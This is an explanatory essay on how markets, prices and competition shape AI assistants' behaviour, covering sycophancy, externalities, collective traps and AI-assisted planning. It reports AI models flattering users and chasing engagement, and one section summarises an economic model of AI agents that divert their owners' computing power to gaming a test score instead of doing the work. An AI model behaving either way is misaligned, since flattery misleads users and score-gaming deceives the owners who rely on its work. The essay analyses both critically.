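A defender of markets could accept all of these results and point out that hardly any of them involve a price. A thumbs-up or another message costs the user nothing. El and Zou's simulated shoppers spent no money. The people whom companion apps pressured to stay said they were more likely to leave, and a company that depended on subscriptions would lose income if they did. On this view, OpenAI's mistake in April was to treat feedback that cost users nothing as a substitute for demand.

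A company's incentives also depend on where its money comes from. Longer conversations bring in more advertising revenue, but under a flat monthly fee they only add to computing costs. A company that relies on subscriptions therefore has a reason to make its product worth renewing, but little reason to prolong conversations. ChatGPT carried no advertisements in April 2025, but that didn't protect its users, and OpenAI was still tracking how often they came back. Even without advertising, a company can value attention because it hopes to turn free users into subscribers or impress investors with its growth.

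Business customers have a strong interest in reliability and can often check for it. They can test a program, and a firm that plans around a flattering sales forecast will find out it was wrong when the sales don't arrive. Even the individuals in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment asked for AI's help more often with complex decisions and with questions that had a right answer. Businesses supply a large share of OpenAI's revenue, so their demand for reliability is a substantial force for accuracy. That force is much weaker where nobody can check the answer, such as whether a first chapter is dull.

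Defenders can also point out that OpenAI reversed itself within four days, faster than any regulator could have acted. Its most vocal users objected to HH at once. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. But OpenAI has described responding to feedback and early usage, not a wave of cancellations, and the complaints worked because the flattery was absurd enough to notice. GG, whose flattery was milder, remained the default for months.

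Competition for users had made OpenAI fix its worst excess quickly, but it later gave the company a reason to make its safer model warmer. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and resisted delusional thinking, and some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

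### When competition cancels out bias

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) formalize the defense of markets mathematically in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They show that a user can do as well with several biased assistants as with one that shares her goals perfectly, if some weighted average of the companies' goals is close to her own.

One example is a doctor who consults several AI systems, each backed by a drug company. Suppose three drugs would help a patient by 8, 6 and 4 units. Each company cares about the patient but also gains 6 units if the doctor prescribes its own drug.

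| Drug prescribed | Benefit to the patient | Company A | Company B | Company C | Average of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 14 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

Companies B and C would each rather sell their own drug than the best one. But exactly one company collects the 6 units whatever the doctor does, so the average is always the patient's benefit plus 2. The average therefore ranks the drugs correctly.

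Suppose the assistants' advice leads the doctor to prescribe drug B. Company A would gain 8 units if she learned the truth and prescribed A instead, and even company C would gain 2. Either company could do better by having its assistant tell her everything it knows. A situation is stable only if no company could gain by changing just its own assistant's behavior, so this one isn't stable.

The general proof works the same way. If one company switched to the most helpful behavior possible, the doctor could listen to that assistant alone and do at least as well as with a perfectly aligned one. If no company wants to switch, that outcome is no better than the present one by any company's goals, or by any weighted average of those goals. One such average matches the doctor's own goals, so she must already be doing as well as she could. If the average differs from her goals by up to ε, she loses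 at most 2ε.

This version requires that one perfectly aligned assistant could teach her the best action, and that it doesn't matter which company's assistant does so. Collina and colleagues prove a similar result without that requirement for a user who evaluates all the assistants and then uses only the best one, which is closer to how people choose a subscription.

They also tested whether the averaging condition is realistic. They had an AI model with one set of instructions stand in for a human judging 1,000 ethical scenarios, and used up to 100 reworded versions of those instructions to simulate imperfect AI systems. The best weighted average of these systems matched the simulated human much more closely than any single system did. They found something similar when they compared AI models' answers to opinion polls with those of real people.

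Averaging tends to cancel the scattered errors that come from rewording instructions, but it doesn't remove a bias that every company shares. Suppose the novelist would get 8 units from going back to her draft and 5 from continuing to chat, and every company gains 6 extra units if she keeps chatting. Each company then values her leaving at 8 and her staying at 11, and so does every average of them, so no company gains by sending her back to work. Sycophancy may be a shared bias of this kind. When Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models from eight companies, every model gave users more arguments for the side they leaned toward than against it.

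A company with the opposite incentive could restore the balance, perhaps one that charges a flat fee and loses money on long conversations. This is a good reason to want AI companies that earn money in different ways. But the theorem also assumes that users know how each assistant behaves and respond in their own best interest. The participants who found a flattering assistant as objective as a critical one did not know how it behaved, and people who keep chatting on impulse are not acting in their own best interest.

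### Rules against following the numbers

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would block a launch over problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty, even if the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to employees who test models by hand. These rules address what went wrong in April more directly than a general principle could. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy before the update, but no test that could block a launch enforced it.

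A rule about engagement also needs someone inside the company with the power to insist on it. A study by OpenAI and MIT found that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this doesn't show that heavy use caused them. Safety researchers then suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small. OpenAI adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

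In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI also told models not to pursue revenue for the company as a goal in itself. When it announced its advertising plans in January 2026, OpenAI said that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue. These commitments address the danger that advertisers will pay for longer conversations, but they address return visits less directly. A company that does not optimize for time spent can still set a target for daily users, as OpenAI had done three months before the announcement.

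Anthropic's constitution, a document published in January 2026 that sets out how Claude should think and behave, tells Claude not to flatter users or optimize for engagement or reliance. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to. Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to value the company's commercial success for its own sake, although the company says it needs that success to pursue its mission.

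The constitution accepts some reliance if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, a user who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. By the same standard, if a novelist gives a thumbs-up to praise for her first chapter, that rating would count for less than her opinion of the praise after an editor had rejected her. Neither Anthropic nor Claude can observe that later opinion when she shares the chapter, so one of them has to guess.

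## Whose costs and wishes never reach the price?

A novelist whose AI assistant praises her too much can cancel her subscription when she finds out. But AI systems also affect people who aren't customers. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction an *externality*. The buyer and seller have no reason to include it in the price they agree on.

Suppose a man who sells kitchen gadgets pays $20 a month for the assistant and has it write persuasive emails to 100,000 strangers. One in a thousand buys something, and he makes $10 on each sale, or $1,000 in all. The recipients each lose a few seconds, worth 5 cents on average, or $5,000 in all. The company's accounts show $20, and a study of willingness to pay would show at most $1,000. Neither figure includes the recipients' $5,000 loss. If the company made the assistant twice as persuasive, the seller would pay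 up to $2,000 for it, and judging by demand, the product would seem to have improved.

Some effects on outsiders don't weaken the argument for prices. When a factory finds a new use for tin, canneries pay more, but tin producers gain what the canneries lose, and the canneries have a good reason to use less. By contrast, when a seller sends spam, nobody gains the time that recipients lose, and the seller has no reason to send less.

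An assistant's tone can affect outsiders too. If gentle feedback leads 1,000 novelists to submit chapters they would otherwise have rewritten, and editors spend five minutes on each submission, the editors, who aren't paying for the assistant, lose about 83 hours.

Competition between AI companies can make such losses larger. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) models consumers who suffer from "information pollution" that grows with the total amount of AI-generated content. If they are sensitive enough to it, cheaper AI production lowers total welfare even though prices fall, and some of the consumers who care most about quality may leave the market. Whether real consumers are that sensitive is an empirical question.

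Future users can also lose. When people publish what AI writes for them, later models are trained on it and may get worse, a problem known as model collapse. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Plotkin, 2026) shows how each person can gain by adopting AI while society as a whole ends up worse off.

### What students would pay for everyone to quit

Even the paying customers can lose. *Braess's paradox of generative AI* (2025) models people who choose between an AI system and an online forum, where each person who switches to the AI makes the forum less useful for those who stay. The paper proves that the AI company's most profitable way of training its system can leave users worse off than if the system did not exist.

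That is a theorem about a model, but Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found something similar among American college students who used TikTok and Instagram. They asked each user to put a value on three kinds of four-week break.

1. **Quitting alone.** The student named the lowest payment she would accept to deactivate her account while everyone else kept theirs. A computer would then draw an offer at random. If the offer was high enough, she could receive it and quit. Exaggerating could not raise the offer, but it could cost her a deal she would have liked.
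2. **Quitting with others.** She did the same on the assumption that the researchers had asked all the other participating students at her university to quit for money.
3. **Everyone quitting.** One student, drawn at random, would decide whether all the participants at the university quit, including herself. The researchers would pay the others whatever they required. Each student could name a sum she would need to receive for choosing this, or a sum she would give up to make it happen.

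| Average among current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when others were also asked | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The first and third rows don't contradict each other, because they compare TikTok with different alternatives. If we value a campus where nobody uses TikTok at zero, using it along with everybody else is worth −$24 to the average user, because she would pay $24 for nobody to use it. She would have to be paid $55 to quit alone, so being the only one without it is worth −$79. She keeps using TikTok because quitting alone would be worse, although she would prefer that nobody used it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*, and it can happen without any mistake or lack of self-control.

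An ordinary study of consumer surplus would record only the $55 and would miss people who don't use the app. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 83% of TikTok's non-users, and 56% of Instagram's, would pay something for a shared break. Among users who wished everyone would quit, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out.

The students may have disliked phones or large technology companies, so the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps. Users still placed a positive value on these apps when everyone would have to give them up, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

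The result for social media may not hold for users in general. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to join the deactivation study, and people who love an app are probably less willing to risk losing it. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Wanting a month's break is also different from wanting a product never to have existed. Although 60% of TikTok users would pay for the shared break, only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok.

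### Has anyone found such a trap for AI?

Estimates of what AI is worth to its users mostly belong in the first row of the table. *What is Generative AI Worth?* reports that in March 2026 American adults would have needed an average of $124.50 to give up AI chatbots for a month, though the median was $11.40. The survey asked people about losing their own access, so it can't show whether some would rather nobody had a chatbot.

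Three of the economists who studied social media have come closer in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025). With two others, they asked 993 American parents how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their teenager. The parents gave an answer for each of four cases, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. A few randomly chosen parents would receive either the subscription or cash, depending on their answer for the case closest to actual use. The average answer was about $11, or more than 60%, higher when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did.

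The researchers also told roughly half the parents about an experiment in which students who had used AI without restrictions later scored nearly 20% lower on a math test taken without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on their children's skills. They would still pay almost as much for it as the other parents would, but 57% of them said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the others.

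In follow-up experiments, hearing that more teenagers used AI did not significantly change parents' opinion of its quality or their support for a ban. This makes it less likely that parents paid more because they took AI's popularity as a sign of quality. Some parents who wanted a ban but let their own child use AI said they didn't want the child to fall behind.

This looks like a trap, but the evidence is weaker than it is for TikTok. The question about a ban involved no money, so nobody knows whether the parents who would pay for a subscription would also pay to have AI removed from every school. The parents were also buying for their children, not themselves.

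Novelists could face the same problem. Suppose ten of them compete for one $5,000 advance, so each has a 10% chance, worth $500. If nine use the assistant and the tenth doesn't, her chance might fall to 5%, so she would pay up to $250 to keep up. When all ten use it, each pays $20 a month and has the same 10% chance as before, while the company earns $200 a month. Readers may still gain, because all ten books could be better, but the novelists' payments don't measure that benefit either.

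### Buyers and citizens

The students had one preference about their own accounts and another about everyone's, a difference some philosophers think is basic. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), the American philosopher Mark Sagoff described asking his own students about a ski resort that Disney had planned for Mineral King, a valley in California's Sierra Nevada. Many of them would have enjoyed skiing there, but almost all thought building the resort would be wrong. Sagoff argued that people act on their own wants as consumers, but as citizens they judge what their community should do, so adding up what they would pay wrongly treats their judgments as wants.

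Elizabeth Anderson argued more broadly in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways, including use, respect and love, and that markets suit only some of these. A person who refuses to sell her vote, for example, would still refuse at a higher price.

Economists reply that people can put a price on these concerns too. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, researchers working for the state of Alaska asked American households what they would pay to prevent another spill like it. They estimated a total of $2.8 billion, although most of the households would never see the Alaskan coast. On this view, Sagoff's students valued both skiing and an unspoiled valley, and a complete calculation would include both.

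Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* suggests another explanation for the gap between what people buy and what they support. Many people may share a goal that none of them can do much to advance alone. The same preferences could then lead someone to give nothing to the cause voluntarily but vote for a tax that makes everyone contribute.

The third question in the social media experiment supports the economists, since students could say, with real money at stake, what a rule for everybody was worth to them. Other surveys are less encouraging. In a well-known 1992 survey, people said they would pay on average about $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. They seem to have been expressing support for a cause rather than valuing the number of birds saved.

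Suppose a novelist pays an AI company for gentle criticism but thinks that AI systems shouldn't flatter people by default. If a million people would each pay $1 a year for a more honest default, the company could count $1 million a year in its favor. Economists are right that the company could put a price on this concern, but it would never show up in ordinary sales figures.

The sum would still leave out the novelist's reasons. She may believe that flattery makes people worse judges of their own work. That is a factual claim, and it is no more likely to be true if more people would pay to act on it. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that when designers represent values as preferences, a reasoned disagreement looks like a difference in taste. The company would do better to ask her why she holds her view and then check whether she is right.

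But people give up little by holding opinions about how an assistant should treat others, and a user who wants kind words about a private poem imposes nothing on anyone. The citizen's view deserves more weight in the case of spam. The gadget seller may hate spam and vote to ban it, yet keep sending it because his competitors do. His subscription would encourage the company to make the assistant more persuasive, even though he would vote for the company to stop.

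### A risk that firms share

AI agents that firms put to work can also harm outsiders. Pinter, in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a paper dated November 25, 2026, asks whether market prices would restrain agents that divert computing power from their owners' work. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, starts from these assumptions:

- An agent divides a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as getting a high score on a test without doing the job. The owner knows this but can't enforce how the agent uses the capacity.
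- The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score. Each extra unit of diverted capacity adds less to the score than the one before.
- Firms need human workers as well as AI, and the number of workers is fixed.
- The more capacity all agents divert, the likelier a shared loss becomes. It would destroy part of every firm's output but leave the agents' scores untouched.

From these assumptions, Pinter derives that an agent which diverts anything will do so until

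m × γY / a = ψ / (b₀ + b).

The left side is the expected profit the firm would lose if the agent diverted one more unit of capacity. Y is output, a is the capacity still doing useful work, γ is how strongly output depends on that capacity, and m is the share of profits that firms expect to keep after allowing for the shared loss. The right side is the resulting gain in the agent's score, where b is the capacity already diverted, ψ is the weight the agent gives to the score, and b₀ is a constant.

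Prices restrain diversion through the left side of the equation, because Y / a rises as a falls. Suppose publishers have AI agents edit manuscripts alongside human editors, and the agents start pursuing readability scores instead. As the amount of useful AI editing falls, publishers want fewer human editors, so editors' wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining hour of useful AI editing more profitable, which gives an agent that cares about profit a reason to return to it.

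The shared risk works against this. As total diversion grows, publishers expect to lose more of their profits, so m falls and useful work becomes less attractive than a score the loss can't affect. In one numerical example, the same economy can settle with agents diverting about 3% or about 87% of capacity, while a third solution, at 35%, is unstable. Under Pinter's formula, the chance of the shared loss is roughly 14% in the first case and 99% in the second. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, their central answers implied a single outcome with relatively little diversion, though this exercise was exploratory and did not measure how agents behave.

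The externality appears when firms decide how much AI capacity to install. Owners consider their own exposure to the shared loss, but each treats the probability of that loss as fixed, because one firm hardly affects it. Pinter shows that in an economy with one industry, they can install too much. In his example they choose 1 unit when about 0.86 would be best for people. With two industries the result can reverse, because more AI capacity for making devices can raise the price of software enough to draw software agents back to useful work. The market may then install too little capacity for devices, so a general tax on AI capacity could do harm.

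Much of the argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that agents care at least somewhat about profit, since otherwise they would not respond to prices. The second is that the shared loss reduces agents' scores less than it reduces profits. If it reduced both equally, it would no longer encourage diversion, although firms would still be putting one another at risk.

### Could AI agents strike a deal?

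The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can settle externalities among themselves if bargaining takes little enough time and money. It usually takes too much. For example, 100,000 recipients of spam can't each negotiate with the sender over 5 cents. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a 2025 essay, Krier proposes that AI agents could negotiate for them. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. In one example, a parent whose child has asthma has an agent that asks a high price for letting diesel trucks use the street, and a delivery company's agent either pays or finds another route.

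With such agents, each recipient could charge the gadget seller 5 cents an email. Writing to everyone would cost him $5,000 and bring in $1,000, so he wouldn't do it. But if 60 of his 100 customers were among 5,000 keen cooks, he could email only the cooks, paying them $250 and bringing in $600. A ban on such emails would prevent this deal, which benefits both him and the cooks.

This requires somebody to decide who holds which rights. If the seller had a right to send email, the 95,000 people who aren't keen cooks could each pay him less than half a cent, a little over $400 in total, to leave them out. The same emails would go out as before, but the people left out would be paying him. Others would then have a reason to buy the assistant and threaten to send spam. Krier accepts that bargaining can't settle the starting rights, and would leave them to existing law and democratic politics.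 He also notes that the starting rights can change the outcome, partly because people demand more to give up a right than they would pay to get it.

The parties also have to be able to find each other. Spam is a fairly easy case, since an agent could refuse any email that arrived without a deposit. Editors could offer quicker replies to novelists who show that a blunt assistant has already criticized their chapter. But people who will use worse models in ten years because of today's AI-generated text have no one to negotiate for them now.

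Agents might help people leave a collective trap by signing contracts that take effect only when enough others sign. The number needed could be large. According to research summarized by BFI, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, about one in four 14- and 15-year-olds complied with Australia's social media ban, but two-thirds would have had to comply before young teenagers thought complying was worthwhile. An agreement among novelists to stop using AI would also need a way to catch cheaters, because the advantage of using AI is greatest when nobody else does.

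Even when negotiation is faster, people can still misstate what they want. When a developer needs every homeowner's consent, Krier suggests that the owners privately enter the lowest price they would accept and that software combine these into a single offer. He argues that owners wouldn't gain by exaggerating, because everyone receives the same price. But if all of them must agree, the offer has to match the highest price entered, so the owner who entered it can raise the offer by asking for more. As a further safeguard, Krier proposes taxing owners on the price they claim.

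Finally, people need something to bargain with. Someone short of cash might accept 1 cent for an email that a richer person wouldn't read for 50 cents, and spammers would then write mostly to the poor. Krier proposes publicly funded agents for people who can't afford them, credits for everyone to spend, and equal votes on matters such as a neighborhood's character. The agents would help poor people negotiate but wouldn't give them more to offer. The credits and votes would give them more, but somebody would have to decide which questions to settle by votes and which by money.

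Krier excludes catastrophic risks from the scheme and leaves them to the state. Pinter's example with three solutions shows one reason why. The shared loss destroys 99% of output, so a firm that had promised to compensate the others would have almost nothing left to pay them.

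## Could AI collect the same knowledge without prices?

Krier's agents would haggle for their owners, so they would still rely on prices. A bolder idea is to replace prices with an AI system that asks everyone what they know and want, then works out what to do. The company deciding how blunt its assistant should be could try this on a small scale, because the assistant already talks to every user.

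Hayek's case against central planning contains four separate obstacles. The planner has to:

1. compute the best plan from all the facts;
2. get those facts from the people who hold them before they go out of date;
3. obtain knowledge that people use but can't put into words;
4. give people a reason to tell the truth.

AI greatly reduces the difficulty of processing and transmitting information, and it makes unspoken knowledge easier to collect. It does much less to get people to report honestly what they know and want.

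### Computing and transmitting

In *Markets and Machines* (March 2026), Boettke and Giguère recall that the economist Vilfredo Pareto thought coordinating even a modest economy would require too many equations to manage. Oskar Lange, the defender of market socialism, later replied that an electronic computer could solve them "in less than half a second", according to Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*. Lange was optimistic, but computing is the obstacle that better machines most clearly reduce. Hayek's argument in his 1945 essay didn't depend on that obstacle, because he treated the problem as pure logic once somebody had the facts.

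Collecting the facts has also become easier. Hayek's shopkeeper knew about surplus stock that nobody at a distant head office could see. Managers at Walmart's headquarters now have detailed sales data from its stores, and may know more than a local shopkeeper about which customers are loyal to peppermint ice cream. An AI company can also interview millions of users and process every answer, which no human staff could do.

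Gogoll notes that a central authority also has to react in time. A novelist may say in January that she wants gentle feedback, but that is little use in March, when her draft is due the next morning. The assistant could, however, ask her again when she pastes in the chapter.

### Who should run the café?

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that these changes will move many decisions toward the center. One example is a chain of cafés whose managers can put effort into learning what their neighborhoods like. As long as that knowledge exists only in a manager's head, she should own the shop and its ovens. Headquarters can't make good use of the ovens without her, and ownership gives her a reason to keep learning, because she could still earn a living from what she knows if she fell out with the chain.

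Once AI can record her knowledge and copy it to headquarters, the benefits of coordinating the cafés may matter more. With N similar cafés, central ownership does better whenever

c > (N / K) × (1 + a × (N + 1) / (N − 1)).

K is the number of cafés that headquarters can keep track of. The multiplier c is how many times as much a manager's extra effort yields when headquarters coordinates her café with others, and a is the share of the uncoordinated yield that she could produce without headquarters. Suppose there are 100 cafés and a is 0.2. If headquarters can track only ten of them, the condition holds only if coordination makes effort 12 times as productive. If AI lets headquarters track all 100, coordination only has to make effort about 1.2 times as productive.

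Some firms centralized in this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell store managers when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest US retailers' share of their sector rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These facts fit the theory, but chains can grow for other reasons, such as bargaining power over suppliers. Large firms also use outside prices to plan. Walmart may decide centrally how much ice cream each store gets, but it hires workers and buys trucks in markets, and its customers can shop elsewhere.

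Knowledge can also flow from headquarters to the café. Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that a franchise's headquarters often has the hard-to-copy skills, such as marketing and managing supplies, while its local managers follow a manual. If AI gives a café owner those skills, she may not need the franchise. A novelist with a good AI editor might likewise need less from a publisher. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but expect central control to prevail where decisions depend heavily on one another.

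By that standard, tone is a poor candidate for central control. How harshly the assistant treats one novelist barely affects how it should treat another, so coordinating the two would gain little, and c is close to 1. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that predictions of what consumers want work less well when preferences are highly idiosyncratic.

 

The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, raises another objection to AI planning, which is that a planner with good information may use it against people. About five million Ukrainians died in the famine of the early 1930s, and he argues that Stalin had enough information to prevent it but used it to extract as much grain as possible. Acemoglu also worries that a few AI companies will become where much of humanity gets its information, and he favors regulation to keep information decentralized. An AI assistant that learns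 what a novelist wants to hear could use that knowledge to improve her book or to keep her chatting.

### Knowledge that people can't put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and economists call such knowledge *tacit*. Cosmos Institute gives the example of a bank manager who meets a local business owner seeking more time to repay a loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and their past meetings, but she couldn't list the clues.

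A planner might train a model on recordings of such meetings. Cars now drive themselves, although Polanyi thought that no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill. Cosmos Institute answers that driving mostly requires seeing and moving, whereas the bank manager has to interpret what people mean. Language models already interpret a good deal of what people mean, which weakens that distinction. Its stronger argument is that somebody has to choose what to record. A bank may keep the transcript and the repayment history but have no record of the handshake.

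AI could get around part of this difficulty for the novelist. Even if she can't describe the kind of criticism that helps her, she can read two sample critiques and pick the more useful one. The assistant can also learn from which suggestions she adopts, but it can't learn from what her agent said over lunch unless she mentions it.

### Does trade create the knowledge?

Many of Hayek's followers think better collection wouldn't solve the problem. Boettke and Giguère argue that prices result from a process of discovery, so there is nothing to collect until people have traded. Cosmos Institute cites the Walkman. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but the company launched it anyway in 1979, and people came to want one partly because it existed.

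Cosmos Institute also retells a story by the economist Israel Kirzner. A mother pays a salesman $5 for a toy that calms her teething child, then sees that it is only marbles in a clear container, which she could have put together at home for less than $1. She had all the facts she needed but hadn't noticed what she could do with them. An AI system that interviewed her the day before would have learned about the marbles but not the idea for the toy, though it might have thought of that itself.

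These examples show that people often have to try something before they know what it is worth to them, but not that they have to pay for it. The company could let users try the blunt assistant free for a week and then ask which version they want to keep. A sale also requires the seller to risk money on a guess and the buyer to give something up. Both matter more when resources are scarce than when the company is choosing the assistant's tone.

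### What AI interviews can predict

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, asked 100 US residents for their views on abortion policy and used a language model to condense them into five statements. In outline, their method works like this:

1. The model writes a statement that a fifth of the participants should find a good summary of their views.
2. It predicts how every participant would rate the statement, and assigns it to the 20 with the highest predicted ratings.
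3. It sets those 20 aside and repeats the process with the rest.

If the model performed both tasks perfectly, no group of 20 or more could find a statement that every member would rate higher than any member would rate their own assigned statement. In tests, the model was given a participant's written views and ratings of four statements, then predicted the rating of a fifth. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

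Fish and colleagues then showed the five statements to 100 new people and matched each person to one. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a sequel, adapts the approach to less structured text, so participants no longer have to rate examples first. The company could use a similar method to write five tone settings that suit different groups, instead of looking for one that suits everybody.

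General interviews have a more mixed record. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) describes a project that interviewed 1,052 people and built an AI stand-in for each. The stand-ins reproduced people's answers to a social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If somebody repeated 80% of her answers, her stand-in would match about 68% of them.

*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) found that interviews helped much less in predicting difficult choices than in predicting survey answers. An AI system interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, and they then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer. A model that read the full interviews predicted 40.0% of their answers, compared with 39.2% for the same model with no information about them and 40.7% for guessing the most common answer.

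The interviews did help the model identify people's self-reported personality type, raising its success rate from 33% to 54%. But when Su and colleagues had another model examine wrong predictions, in 85% of cases it found nothing in the transcript that pointed to the person's actual choice. The sample was small, though the results rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points in predicting choices.

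Fish and colleagues gave the model opinions on the same subject as the statements it had to predict, while Su and colleagues used interviews about people's lives in general. A company that wants to know how to criticize a novelist's chapter should therefore ask her about criticism, preferably with examples, rather than about her personality.

A good interview may also help people work out what they want, a kind of discovery that Hayek's followers usually credit to markets. Participants in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) talked to an AI interviewer about their taste in images. When asked whether this had deepened their understanding of their own preferences, they gave average scores in the high sixes on a seven-point scale.

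AI can also make bidding easier instead of replacing it. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) studies students competing for places on university courses. Students may want one course only if they also get another, and listing every such combination is tiring. When a language model worked from a single plain-language description by each student, efficiency rose by up to 20%. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) found in simulated auctions that AI go-betweens could reach nearly efficient results with a fifth as many questions as an older method.

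### When it pays to exaggerate

The participants in the opinion and dilemma studies had little reason to lie, but users would have a reason if their answers decided how the assistant treated everybody. Suppose an AI interviewer asks the 100 users to rate from 0 to 10 how much tone matters to them, and the company adopts whichever tone gets the higher total. If everyone is honest, the 40 who want blunt criticism each say 4, the 60 who want gentle criticism each say 1, and blunt criticism wins by 160 to 60.

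But anyone can say 10 without giving anything up. Once everybody does, gentle criticism wins by 600 to 400, the same result as a simple vote. Removing the upper limit would only reward whoever named the largest number.

A payment can make exaggeration unprofitable. For example, suppose three writers share one assistant. Dora would pay $9 for it to be blunt, while Emil would pay $4 and Faye $3 for it to be gentle. Each names a sum, and the side with the higher total wins. Anyone whose sum changes the result pays the company the net loss this change causes the other two. Economists call this payment a *Clarke tax*, after Edward Clarke.

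If all three are honest, bluntness wins by $9 to $7. Dora changed the result, so she pays $7 for something worth $9 to her. If Emil instead claims $7, gentleness wins by $10 to $9. Without him, bluntness would have won by $9 to $3, so he pays the $6 difference for a result worth only $4 to him, which leaves him worse off than if he had told the truth. The sums still depend on how much money each writer has. A limited budget of artificial currency would avoid this if the writers had other uses for the currency.

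An AI interviewer could try to catch exaggeration without any payment. It could ask Emil why gentleness matters so much to him, or check whether he stops writing after harsh replies. This would expose careless lies, but once users learned which evidence counted, they could produce it, perhaps with another AI system's help. Closer checking would also require more surveillance. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, lists getting truthful answers, gaming of measures and surveillance among the problems that AI planning would still face. A *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by Human Progress argues that simulated markets can't reveal what people truly value, because nobody bears the consequences.

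### Letting each user choose

The three writers have a reason to exaggerate only because they share an assistant. With separate assistants, a novelist can set hers to "blunt" and a hobbyist can set his to "gentle". If she overstated her wish, she would get harsher notes than she wanted. The company doesn't have to compare how strongly they feel, because both can have what they want. No price is needed, and the decision stays with the person who knows about the deadline, as Hayek recommended.

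*The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a July 2026 essay by the AI company Thinking Machines, extends Hayek's argument to values as well as knowledge. It proposes that people and organizations train their own models because, it argues, written instructions change a model's surface behavior but not its deeper habits. A novelist who asks her assistant to be blunt, for example, might find that it drops the compliments but still avoids telling her that the plot doesn't work. Thinking Machines builds tools for customizing models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

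Most people may never touch the settings. The designer Jared Spool once collected the settings files of Microsoft Word users and found that fewer than 5% had changed anything. That was an informal study of older software, but ChatGPT's users also seem to leave much of the choice to the company. In August 2025, soon after GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to reason at length, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of users using reasoning models each day had risen from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers and from under 1% to 7% among free users. These increases suggest that most users will get whatever the default is, though they don't measure how many people would adjust a tone setting.

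The assistant can reduce this problem by asking a short question at the right moment, such as whether the novelist wants a list of faults or encouragement to finish the draft. Many people who would never open a settings menu might answer, but the company still has to guess for those who don't. Users may also choose poorly, since a first-time novelist knows how criticism feels but perhaps not which kind improves a second draft. The company may have useful general knowledge about this, which the assistant can share before she chooses.

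Some decisions can't be made separately for each person. The three writers might share an assistant because they are writing one book, and a teacher may want every student's essay to get equally strict comments. Users of one company's assistant also share most of its training, unless they can afford to train their own model.

Users would also compete for computing power. Writing a blunt sentence takes no more of it than writing a gentle one, but reading a whole manuscript three times before commenting takes much more than reading one chapter. If the more careful reading were a free setting, many users would turn it on even for work that hardly needed it, and a student with a thesis due might have to wait. The company would again need prices, rations or a limited budget to find out who was willing to give something up for the extra care.

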